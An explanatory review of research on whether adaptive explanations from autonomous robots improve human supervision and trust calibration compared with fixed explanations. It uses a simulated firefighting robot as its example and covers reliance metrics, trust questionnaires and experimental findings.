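# Do adaptive explanations improve human supervision of autonomous robots, and trust in them, compared with fixed explanations?

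## What are adaptive explanations, and what are they compared with?

An adaptive explanation explains a robot's decision, and its content, amount, format or timing changes according to a rule. The rule may depend on the person receiving the explanation, the situation, or just the number of earlier explanations. A fixed explanation has the same form every time. Researchers in human-robot interaction compare the two because robots now do a good deal of work without step-by-step commands, while people remain responsible for the outcome. Someone has to supervise the robot, which is hard to do well without knowing why it acts as it does.

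### Supervising a robot that decides for itself

The supervisor is the person who monitors the robot and can override its decisions. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) describe this role as "on the loop", meaning that the robot acts and the person steps in when necessary. It falls between being "in the loop", where the human has to approve everything the robot does, and "off the loop", where the human approves nothing.

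A simulated firefighting robot will serve as the example throughout. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed the simulation with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, and Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, a bachelor's thesis at the same university, used a version in which the robot's name is Brutus. The supervisor sees a floor plan of a burning building and a chat panel with buttons. Brutus searches the rooms, puts out fires and carries mildly injured victims to safety. Critically injured victims need human firefighters. Four kinds of decision come up along the way:

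- whether to continue an offensive deployment, which puts rescue first, or switch to a defensive one, which puts fighting the fire first;
- whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate a victim first;
- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire;
- whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

Who makes each decision depends on its predicted moral sensitivity, a score for how morally weighty it is. In the version by Verhagen and colleagues the score runs from zero to six and comes from formulas fitted to the ratings of 54 people. For the decision to send in a firefighter, the formula is

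*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

where *R* is the number of minutes the building can still withstand the fire, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant source, *M* is 4.47. A robot with an allocation threshold of 3.5 hands that decision to the supervisor. A robot with a threshold of 5.0 keeps it. Verhagen and colleagues built both robots, and Ibanez set the threshold for Brutus at 4.1.

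The supervisor therefore monitors the robot, makes decisions when the robot asks, and overrides it when it has kept a decision it should not have kept or has decided badly. Overriding means taking a decision away from the robot or reversing it. The supervisor can also hand a decision back to the robot. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe the aim of the scheme as leaving moral decisions to humans and the rest to robots. This division depends on the accuracy of the robot's score. If Brutus underrates the sensitivity of a decision, it will not ask the supervisor to decide, and the error will be corrected only if the supervisor notices it.

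### Trust that matches the robot

A supervisor can't check everything a robot does, so supervision depends heavily on trust. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, define trust, following earlier research on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that designers should aim for trust calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a robot and how much the robot deserves it, rather than simply more trust. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, describe a similar ideal, "justified trust", which is based on what the robot can actually do and on enough information to understand its behaviour.

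Poor calibration appears in people's behaviour as over-reliance or under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting the robot's wrong decisions, as when Brutus decides to send a firefighter into a room that is too dangerous, without handing the decision to the supervisor, and the supervisor lets it stand. Under-reliance is rejecting the robot's right decisions, for instance by taking back every routine choice about which fire to put out. Trust is an attitude, though, and can differ from reliance. A supervisor with serious doubts about Brutus may still let a decision pass because three other things are happening on the screen.

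Trust also has to be calibrated to the specific situation or task. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a vehicle that has learned mostly from motorway driving and does worse in city streets, so one overall level of trust would be wrong in at least one of those places. Similarly, a supervisor might reasonably let Brutus decide the order of evacuation but closely check every decision to send people into the building. The right level of trust also changes over time. Verhagen's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes calibration as a process in which people adjust their trust over repeated interactions as the robot proves more or less reliable.

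### What counts as an explanation

Robots can send a great many messages that explain nothing. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, separate transparency, which is disclosing what the robot knows, does or decides, from explainability, which is clarifying what it has disclosed by giving reasons. "Moving to office 7" is transparent. "Moving to office 7 because it is the closest room not yet searched" is an explanation as well. (Usage varies: Mazzola and colleagues treat transparency as the broader term and explainability as one part of it.)

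Verhagen's dissertation lists three common types of reasons. Feature contributions, which the dissertation calls feature attributions, show how much each input raised or lowered the robot's prediction; for Brutus, a chart breaks the sensitivity score into its parts. A confidence explanation states how certain the robot is that its decision is correct. A contrastive explanation clarifies why the robot made one decision and not another, typically by saying what would have had to differ for it to choose the other. One of the firefighting robots in the 2025 study by Verhagen and colleagues gave another type of reason, the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which describes what is at stake more than the robot's calculation.

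### What triggers the change, and what changes

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes customisation, adaptation and personalisation as regions on a continuum. In customisation, users choose the settings themselves. In adaptation, the robot responds to its context. In personalisation, it also learns about a particular individual and keeps a user model, which is a running estimate of something about the person, such as trust, workload or performance. Here, "adaptive" covers adaptation and personalisation but not customisation, such as a supervisor picking "short messages" from a menu.

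It helps to ask two questions of any adaptive explanation: what triggers the change, and what changes.

The simplest trigger for adapting an explanation is a count. Ibanez's version of Brutus counted how often each kind of decision had come up and gave a shorter explanation each time it recurred. It had no user model and used the count as a proxy for the supervisor's growing familiarity, so it shortened its explanations at the same rate whether the supervisor understood the chart at once or never did.

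Other robots adapt their explanations to what they estimate about the person. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, built three such agents for a simulated search and rescue task. One inferred the user's trust from how many of its suggestions the user followed or rejected, and gave more of its reasoning as trust fell. The second gave more reasoning when the user's performance dropped, and the third when the user's workload was light. Explanations can also adapt to the person's preferences. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with the help of a fallible assistant. At every junction, people were asked whether they wanted more explanations of the kind they had just seen,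 and the assistant weighed their answers against their mistakes.

Explanations can also be adapted more coarsely, according to a person's role. Mazzola and colleagues suggest simplified explanations for everyday users and more detailed ones for developers. Explanations can also change with the situation, whoever the user is. *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025) describes a way to do this with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place to mark the current state of a system. The adaptive robot in the 2022 study by Verhagen and colleagues took into account both the situation and what it had already said. Once it had given a reason, it generally left that reason out in similar cases, and when less than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

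As for what changes, the commonest answer is the amount. Here is one decision as Brutus might explain it the first time, paraphrased from Ibanez's wording and with invented numbers:

> The offensive deployment began 40 minutes ago. Should the team continue it or switch to a defensive one? The decision is yours because its predicted moral sensitivity (4.6) is above the level at which I decide alone. You have no time limit and can pass the decision back to me. The chart shows what each feature added to the score.

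After several repetitions the same decision shrinks to something like this:

> Carry on, or change to defensive? Your decision: sensitivity 4.6. No rush, or delegate. Contributions:

The chart also loses detail, in four stages. The options and the score remain, but the elapsed time and any mention of the threshold disappear, so the short message makes full sense only to someone who remembers the long one.

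Robots can also vary an explanation's type, format or timing. To vary the type, a robot might switch from feature contributions to a contrastive explanation. Silva and colleagues' assistant varied the format, choosing between a sentence, a highlighted image and a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no tests). *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), a study of AI assistants rather than robots, varied the timing by showing people reasons against the assistant's suggestion only when their trust was high.

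### The four comparison conditions

An experiment on adaptive explanations needs something to compare them with, and researchers have used four quite different things.

The first comparison is with no explanation, though this rarely means that the robot says nothing. The "silent" robot in the 2022 study still asked for help when it needed it, and even the most basic messages in the 2025 firefighting study gave the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide.

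A fixed baseline keeps one form throughout. Ibanez's was the full first-time message, chart included, at every occurrence.

A random baseline chooses the form of each explanation by chance. Such baselines are easy to miss because papers do not always label them as random. The "non-personalized" agent in the 2023 study by Verhagen and colleagues randomly changed the reasoning it gave from one decision to the next, and Silva and colleagues also call random explanations "no personalization". Both labels are accurate, since neither system used any information about the person, but neither system gave fixed explanations.

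The last condition is always explaining. It matters most when the adaptive rule decides when to explain, because the natural comparison is then a system that explains at every moment. *Less or More* (2025), on explanations for very small devices, compares explanations that appear and disappear with ones that stay on the screen.

| Study | Trigger | What changes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
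| Verhagen and colleagues, 2022 | Reasons already given; time left | Amount | No explanation; actions without reasons; always explaining |
| Verhagen and colleagues, 2023 | Trust, workload or performance | Amount | Random form |
| Ibanez, 2024 | Number of past occurrences | Amount | Fixed full form |
| Silva and colleagues, 2025 | Preference and mistakes | Format | Random form; fixed sentences; preference alone; mistakes alone |
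| Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025 | Trust | Timing | No intervention; always intervening |

### Why beating a random form is not enough

Suppose that supervisors make an average of 2 mistakes in 20 decisions when the explanations are sentences, 4 when they are highlighted images and 6 when they are decision trees. If a robot picks the format at random, supervisors will make an average of (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4 mistakes. If an adaptive robot ends up showing sentences 60% of the time, images 30% and trees 10%, they will make an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 3. That is a quarter fewer mistakes than with the random robot, but more than the 2 they would make with a robot that always used sentences.

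The supervisors in this example were all alike, so the adaptive robot had no individual differences to adapt to. It did better than the random robot only because it showed the bad formats less often.

Suppose we count the mistakes each person makes with each explanation format. A random baseline is the average number of mistakes over all people and all formats. The best fixed format is the one with the lowest average across people. Perfect adaptation gives each person the format they do best with, so it can never do worse than the best fixed format, which can never do worse than the random baseline. The most that adaptation can gain over a well-chosen fixed format is the difference between perfect adaptation and the best fixed format. That difference exists only if different people do best with different formats, or if the same person does at different moments. A real robot has to guess which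 format suits whom, so it will achieve only part of this gain and may well do worse than the best fixed format.

This arithmetic assumes that a format works equally well whichever format came before it. If switching formats confuses people, a random baseline is even weaker, because it switches constantly and for no reason. Silva and colleagues kept each participant on one format for a whole task in their preliminary study because of this risk.

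Random baselines vary the explanations people see, as adaptive explanations do, so they help to separate the effect of matching an explanation to a person from the effect of variety alone. The comparison is still rough unless both conditions contain the same mix of explanations. For example, an agent that explains more whenever trust falls may explain more overall than a random one.

Researchers who use a fixed baseline have to choose its form, and outperforming a bad fixed explanation is weak evidence that adapting helps. Silva and colleagues addressed this by running the preliminary study, with 30 participants, to find the strongest of their three formats, which was sentences. They then included a condition that used only sentences. Ibanez instead used the most detailed version as the fixed explanation, and acknowledged that a plainer message without the chart might have been a more revealing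 comparison.

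## How can one tell whether supervision and trust have improved?

How often supervisors override a robot and how much they trust it can be misleading measures for comparing adaptive explanations with fixed ones. Supervisors may override the robot more often without supervising it any better, and they may trust it more without having better reason to.

### Counting overrides

The simplest measure comes straight from the log of the task:

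disagreement rate = supervisor's interventions / decisions the robot allocated

In the firefighting simulation, an intervention is any change the supervisor makes to the robot's choice of who decides, called an allocation. In their 2025 study, Verhagen and colleagues instead report an agreement rate, the share of allocations the supervisor left unchanged. An agreement rate of 0.8 means the supervisor changed 20% of allocations.

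Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions, 4 of them wrong. Asha overrides exactly those 4. Ben overrides 4 of the 16 right ones and none of the wrong ones. Both have a disagreement rate of 20%, but only Asha supervises well. If each decision has just two options, Asha ends up with 20 right decisions and Ben with 12, compared with 16 for the robot on its own.

To tell Asha from Ben, we need to look separately at what each does with wrong advice and with right advice. ("Advice" here includes any decision that the robot will carry out unless the supervisor stops it.)

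over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

under-reliance = right advice rejected / right advice given

Asha scores 0/4 and 0/16. Ben scores 4/4 and 4/16. The table adds two more supervisors: Carla, who never intervenes, and Dev, who overrides everything.

| Supervisor | Overrides | Disagreement rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
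| Asha | The 4 wrong decisions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Ben | 4 right decisions | 20% | 100% | 25% | 12 |
| Carla | None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 16 |
| Dev | All 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

A study has to report both over-reliance and under-reliance, because Carla avoids under-reliance by accepting every decision and Dev avoids over-reliance by accepting none. The measures are also coarse. With only 4 wrong decisions, over-reliance can take just five values, and each missed error raises it by 25 percentage points.

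*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) objects to measuring reliance by agreement. Someone who accepts the robot's decision may have reached the same decision independently, and then it is odd to say that they relied on the robot. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking people to decide first, showing them the advice, and then letting them change their minds. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and found that 20 did this.

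Raees and Papangelis therefore define over-reliance differently, as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases in which they at first disagreed with the advice. The two formulas can give very different results, so a figure for over-reliance means little unless the formula is given too. Suppose the AI gives 4 pieces of wrong advice. In 2 of these cases the person had already made the same mistake. In the other 2 the person was right at first, then gave in to the advice once and resisted it once. The person also disagreed at first with 6 pieces of right advice. By the simple formula over-reliance is 3/4, or 75%, because the person ended up agreeing with 3 of the 4 pieces of wrong advice. By the formula in the review it is 1/8, or 12.5%, because the person changed a right answer to a wrong one in 1 of the 8 cases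 of initial disagreement.

A robot has usually made its decision before the supervisor looks. The simple formulas therefore suit supervisors of robots better, but we can't tell from the results how often a supervisor weighed the robot's decision and how often they just happened to agree with it.

All these rates also require researchers to know which of the robot's decisions were wrong, and moral decisions have no ready standard for judging that. Verhagen and colleagues derived one from the survey behind their sensitivity formulas, which asked respondents how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision. Comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2, so they assigned decisions at or above that value to a human, while acknowledging that the threshold is subjective. A "wrong" decision in their experiment is therefore one the robot made when a human should have, or the reverse,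 regardless of whether it was better to evacuate the victim or put out the fire.

### Measuring attention and knowledge

Researchers can learn little from overrides when a supervisor never intervenes, because the supervisor may be watching closely and agreeing with the robot, or not watching at all. They can also measure neglect tolerance, which is how long a supervisor leaves the robot alone while doing another task, by giving supervisors a second task and recording how they divide their time. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) used this method alongside surveys in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, and it detected changes in trust that the surveys missed.

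Whether longer neglect is better or worse depends on how often the robot is wrong, though. If a robot makes 20 decisions in 15 minutes, a supervisor who looks away for three minutes misses 4 of them. If the robot is wrong once in 100 decisions, the supervisor will miss an average of 0.04 errors, and looking away could be sensible delegation. If it is wrong once in 5, they will miss an average of 0.8, and looking away could be negligence. How long people look away also depends on the second task, since an absorbing or urgent one will draw them away even from a robot they don't trust.

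Quizzes measure the supervisor's situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what will happen next. Verhagen and colleagues used a technique from 1988 in which the researcher pauses the task to ask questions. They paused it after five and ten minutes and asked eight multiple-choice questions each time. Half were about the fire, such as how many victims the team had rescued so far, or what to decide if a critically injured victim turned up while the temperature was close to the safety threshold. The other half were about the robot, such as which victim it had found in a particular office, or when it would make a decision itself.

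With four options per question, a supervisor who guesses throughout will average 25%, so a score of 40% is only 15 points above chance. Some questions also matter less than others, since a supervisor can forget who was in office 1 and still know when to take a decision away from the robot. Ben might even get every question right and still fail to act on what he knows. The first pause could also change what it is meant to measure, because supervisors then know what sort of thing to memorise before the second.

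### Asking people how much they trust the robot

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Verhagen and colleagues used a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) gives all 16 of its short items. Eight measure capacity trust, the belief that the robot is competent, and eight measure moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere.

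| Kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Capacity | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

People rate the robot on each item from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), or tick "does not fit". The capacity score and the moral score are each the average of eight items, and "does not fit" answers count as missing.

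The "does not fit" option spares people from giving meaningless answers, but it can shift the score. Suppose a supervisor gives Brutus a 6 on all four ethical items and a 2 on all four sincere ones. Moral trust is then (4 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 4. If the same supervisor decides that sincerity makes no sense for a robot and ticks "does not fit" for those four items, moral trust is 6, even though their opinion of Brutus's ethics hasn't changed.

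Questionnaire items that people think don't apply to robots are mostly a problem for measuring moral trust. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021), people read about a robot guiding them out of a burning office, then rated it on an early version of the questionnaire with extra options for items that did not apply. On average, they marked 34% of the ethical and sincere items as inapplicable to robots in general, compared with 7% of the reliable and capable items. In a second experiment, the figure for the ethical and sincere items was 19% for the evacuation robot but only 4% for a talking humanoid that had broken a promise in a computer game. People's views on whether robots can be ethical or sincere therefore seem to depend on the robot they are rating.

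Average scores barely changed when Chita-Tegmark and colleagues removed these options and made people rate every item. For the evacuation robot, the average on the ethical and sincere items was 4.03 out of 7 either way. But some ratings did not reflect how far people would trust the robot with a moral decision. Some participants agreed strongly that the robot was genuine because they could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, while others gave low ratings because robots have no feelings.

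The evidence that the questionnaire works is mixed. Its subscales are internally consistent, meaning that people who rate a robot highly on one item in a subscale tend to rate it highly on the others, but this doesn't show that the items measure trust. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, recorded in the entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) that the scale's main publication reported no test of validity. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, also call for more validation. They report that subscale scores often correlate above 0.5, so people who think a robot capable usually think it ethical too. However, when Ullman gave people new information about one quality of a robot or a person, scores on the matching subscale tended to change most.

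The length of the questionnaire may not matter much for detecting a rise or fall in trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared this questionnaire with another established one and with a single question, in a simulated COVID-19 triage task. All three were about equally sensitive, at least when the robot did something that clearly broke trust. The longer questionnaire is still useful for separating capacity trust from moral trust, which a single question can't do.

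### Asking whether the explanations were good

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system being explained. Its scale consists of statements about the explanation, such as that it is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for the user's goals and helps the user judge when to trust the system. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used this scale with eight items, each with five answers from "completely disagree" to "completely agree".

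The word "feel" in the definition matters because people can feel that they understand a robot and be mistaken. The scale has also had little validation. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They then had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 12.75 points higher. Researchers often judge the size of such a difference by the effect size d, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The pooled standard deviation here was about 8.4, so d was about 1.5, which is very large. With only eight people, however, the difference did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance.

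The bad explanations were sparse, contained irrelevant details and were wrong in places. A scale that distinguishes them from good explanations may not distinguish a full explanation from a competent shorter one, a distinction many studies of adaptive explanations need.

The scale may also be biased towards longer explanations. The draft included an item on whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, but Hoffman and colleagues dropped it from their analysis because many raters found it confusing. It was the only item that could lower an explanation's score for including too much detail, and the items on sufficient detail and completeness remained. When Brutus shortens a message because the supervisor has seen it five times, the supervisor may well rate it as less complete even though they have all the information they need.

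### Combining the measures into one control score

Verhagen and colleagues also wanted to measure meaningful human control, the idea that people should remain in control of an autonomous system and therefore morally responsible for what it does. They combined five components, each normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to normalise a rating is to subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The last column of the table gives invented scores for one supervisor.

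| Component | How Verhagen and colleagues measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion of control | Seven survey questions, on matters such as time pressure and comfort with decisions | 0.75 |
| Involvement | Quiz about the fire | 0.88 |
| Understanding of the robot | Quiz about the robot | 0.25 |
| Interaction with the robot | Share of allocations the supervisor handled correctly | 0.90 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two survey questions on how responsible the person and the robot are | 0.83 |

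The control score is the lowest of the five:

control = min(exertion, involvement, understanding, interaction, responsibility)

This supervisor scores 0.25. The average would have been 0.72, which is high for someone who did no better than guessing on the quiz about the robot. A high minimum requires every component to be good, whereas an average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. If the supervisor scored 1 on the other four components, the average would rise to 0.85 but the minimum would stay at 0.25.

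Scoring control by its lowest component makes sense if every component is necessary, which is plausible, since a person who feels fully responsible for a robot they don't understand isn't really controlling it. But an explanation that greatly improves the other four components and leaves the lowest unchanged will appear to have achieved nothing, and one unlucky quiz can determine the whole score. The components also aren't directly comparable, since researchers can lower a quiz score by writing harder questions. In the experiment, understanding of the robot was the lowest component more often than any other, and some of the quiz questions used to measure it were about who had been in which office.

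The interaction component also makes it harder to compare robots. The robot with a threshold of 3.5 hands over every decision above that level, so its supervisor can get a perfect interaction score by changing nothing. To get the same score with the robot whose threshold is 5.0, a supervisor must reallocate every decision from 4.2 to 5.0 that the robot kept. A difference in control between the two robots therefore partly reflects how much correction each one needed.

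Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, instead distinguish how much control people feel they have, whether the team follows official guidelines, and whether it acts on the person's own moral values. They warn that following the guidelines is only weak evidence of control, because a system may comply by coincidence. For example, if Carla's robot happened to be right every time, she would look like an excellent supervisor even though she never intervenes.

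### Why the robot has to make mistakes

Sanneman and Shah recommend pairing a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with an experiment. Participants judged from photographs of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar plates, and 65 people saw both kinds.

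Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates, by 3.68 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both explanations. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the plates. Since there were only two possible answers, they over-relied on the AI 52% of the time with the lists, which they trusted more, and 37% of the time with the plates.

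If the AI had always been right, Buçinca and colleagues would have found that the ingredient lists raised trust without reducing accuracy, and might reasonably have recommended them. The lists reduced accuracy only because the AI sometimes erred. If a robot never makes a mistake, over-reliance is undefined (0/0), accepting everything is the perfect strategy, and any explanation that raises trust looks like an improvement. Higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, and a study needs a robot that is sometimes wrong to test whether people can tell when it does.

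The mistakes must also be ones the supervisor could notice and correct, and there must be enough of them to give a usable rate. The firefighting robots differ greatly in this respect. By the yardstick of 4.2, the robot with a threshold of 5.0 regularly kept decisions that belonged to the supervisor, while Ibanez's Brutus, with a threshold of 4.1, never did, so its supervisors had none to take back.

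## Do robot explanations help supervisors at all?

Adapting explanations has little value unless explanations help supervisors to begin with. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing robots that explain their decisions with robots that don't, and fuller explanations with sparser ones. Explanations often make people trust a robot more and feel they understand it better. They help people catch the robot's mistakes much less reliably, and seem to do so mainly when they contain an obvious clue that the robot is wrong.

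### Explanations that give the error away

Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* provides the best evidence that explanations can improve supervision. People played an online game in which a simulated robot scouted eight buildings in a town and declared each one safe or dangerous. The player then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but a player who met danger without it died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again.

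One robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong, and every error was a dangerous building judged safe. Each robot came in three versions. One gave only its verdict, one added how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and one added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Each player completed three missions with one robot, and the analysis covered 140 people.

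| With the faulty robot | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure in the table except the share of advice that people followed. With the reliable robot, neither explanation significantly changed any measure. This makes sense for decisions, because people can't improve on the advice of a robot that is always right.

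Wang and colleagues did not report over-reliance, but we can estimate it from these averages. When the robot is right, following its advice and deciding correctly are the same thing. The two rates therefore differ only because of wrong advice. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong and *o* is the over-reliance rate, then

advice followed − correct decisions = *wo* − *w*(1 − *o*) = *w*(2*o* − 1)

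With *w* at 1/6, people who heard only the verdict accepted about 57% of the faulty robot's wrong advice. People who also heard its confidence accepted about 28%, and people who heard the sensor readings accepted about a third. Under-reliance was also lower with explanations, at about 4% with confidence and 9% with sensor readings, compared with 22% for the verdict alone. These figures are rough because players who died searched some buildings again and may have received a different share of wrong advice.

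People who heard confidence levels trusted the faulty robot (6.15) almost as much as the perfect one (6.18), but they were also good at telling the faulty robot's right advice from its wrong advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that they trusted it more because a robot that signals when it may be wrong is more useful than one that doesn't. The similar scores therefore don't necessarily show poor calibration, because an overall trust score can't distinguish this kind of trust from blind faith.

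Another explanation in the same game did not help. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a version in which the robot reported only its chemical sensor and its camera. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information.) The camera was the faulty part, so people who heard that it had detected no gunmen could not tell whether gunmen were there. With the faulty robot, they made correct decisions 74.0% of the time and succeeded in 43.0% of missions, no better than people who heard only the verdict. The version with the microphone worked because the microphone could pick up a hostile conversation that contradicted the camera.

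For the faulty robot, the two papers report the same averages in the conditions they share, except for one mission success rate, which differs by 0.1 percentage points. They almost certainly draw on the same players, so they count as one experiment. That experiment may be biased. In the larger analysis, all 18 people with incomplete data came from the groups that received explanations. If people who found the explanations confusing were more likely to give up, the results from the remaining players would make the explanations look better than they were.

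### Trust after the robot does something unexpected

People may want an explanation most when a robot departs from the plan. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect military supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by the bridge, as planned. In the main mission, it turned off the planned route. It did so silently for half the participants, while for the rest it gave spoken updates throughout and explained at the turn that the river had dried up and it had found a faster route.

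Just after the turn, people trusted the robot that explained itself 1.2 points more on a seven-point scale than the silent one. Trust in the silent robot had fallen, while trust in the other had held steady. The explanation didn't increase workload, measured by people's own ratings and by how well they did a second task, counting barrels along the way. Only one of the robots spoke, so its voice alone could have made it seem more trustworthy. But routine updates such as "Moving to location: straight ahead" had not raised trust during training, which suggests that the explanation mattered more than the voice.

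The extra trust was not necessarily justified, because the explanation protected trust in a bad decision as well as in a good one. The shortcut succeeded for half of each group, but for the other half the riverbed contained quicksand and the mission failed. The robot gave the same explanation in both cases, so people couldn't tell which robot to trust. They also had to stay close to the robot, so they couldn't override it even if they had doubts. Once they learned the outcome, trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and having heard an explanation did not reduce the effect of failure.

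In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot refuses to help. In their firefighting game, 38 people put out some fires alone and others with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building, out of the player's sight. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

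| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, compared with only about halfway among players who had heard "I'm busy". The difference at the end was statistically significant. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the reason helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was significant, but the two are too similar for this to show much about the effect of explaining.

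The study also compared a bad reason with a good one, since "I'm busy" is itself a reason. Players learned from the fuller message that the robot was rescuing somebody, which would improve most people's opinion of a teammate. A robot that truthfully explained that it had misjudged its priorities might recover much less trust, perhaps rightly.

In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the benefit was largest straight after the unexpected turn and shrank to 0.8 points by the end, but in the experiment by Webb and colleagues it took time to appear. One possible reason is that a promised shortcut does the person no harm at first, while a refusal leaves them facing a fire alone, even if the robot has a good reason.

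The benefit can also disappear with experience. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, people supervised a new mobile robot while doing a task of their own. Some first received an explanation of how the robot would behave. During the first trials, these supervisors concentrated more on their own task than those who had received no explanation. After several trials, the difference faded and both groups trusted the robot equally. Apparently, the supervisors without an explanation had learned the same things by watching the robot work. If so, a robot could reasonably explain less as its supervisor gains experience, at least while it keeps behaving in familiar ways.

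### How much to explain

A longer explanation can be worse than a shorter one. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so their reasons can be listed automatically. Suppose a robot running such a program is fetching coffee and picks up its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that Ann is not in her office, where there is another coffee machine, and that the robot prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

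Winikoff gave people six written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. The analysis covered 104 people. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two robots was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the robot had done the right thing than people who read none.

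Part of the contrastive explanation's advantage over the full one seems to come from avoiding the harm that a long explanation does. Without the group that received no explanation, the contrastive one would have looked like a clear success. People's preferences also didn't reliably indicate which explanation worked better. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest.

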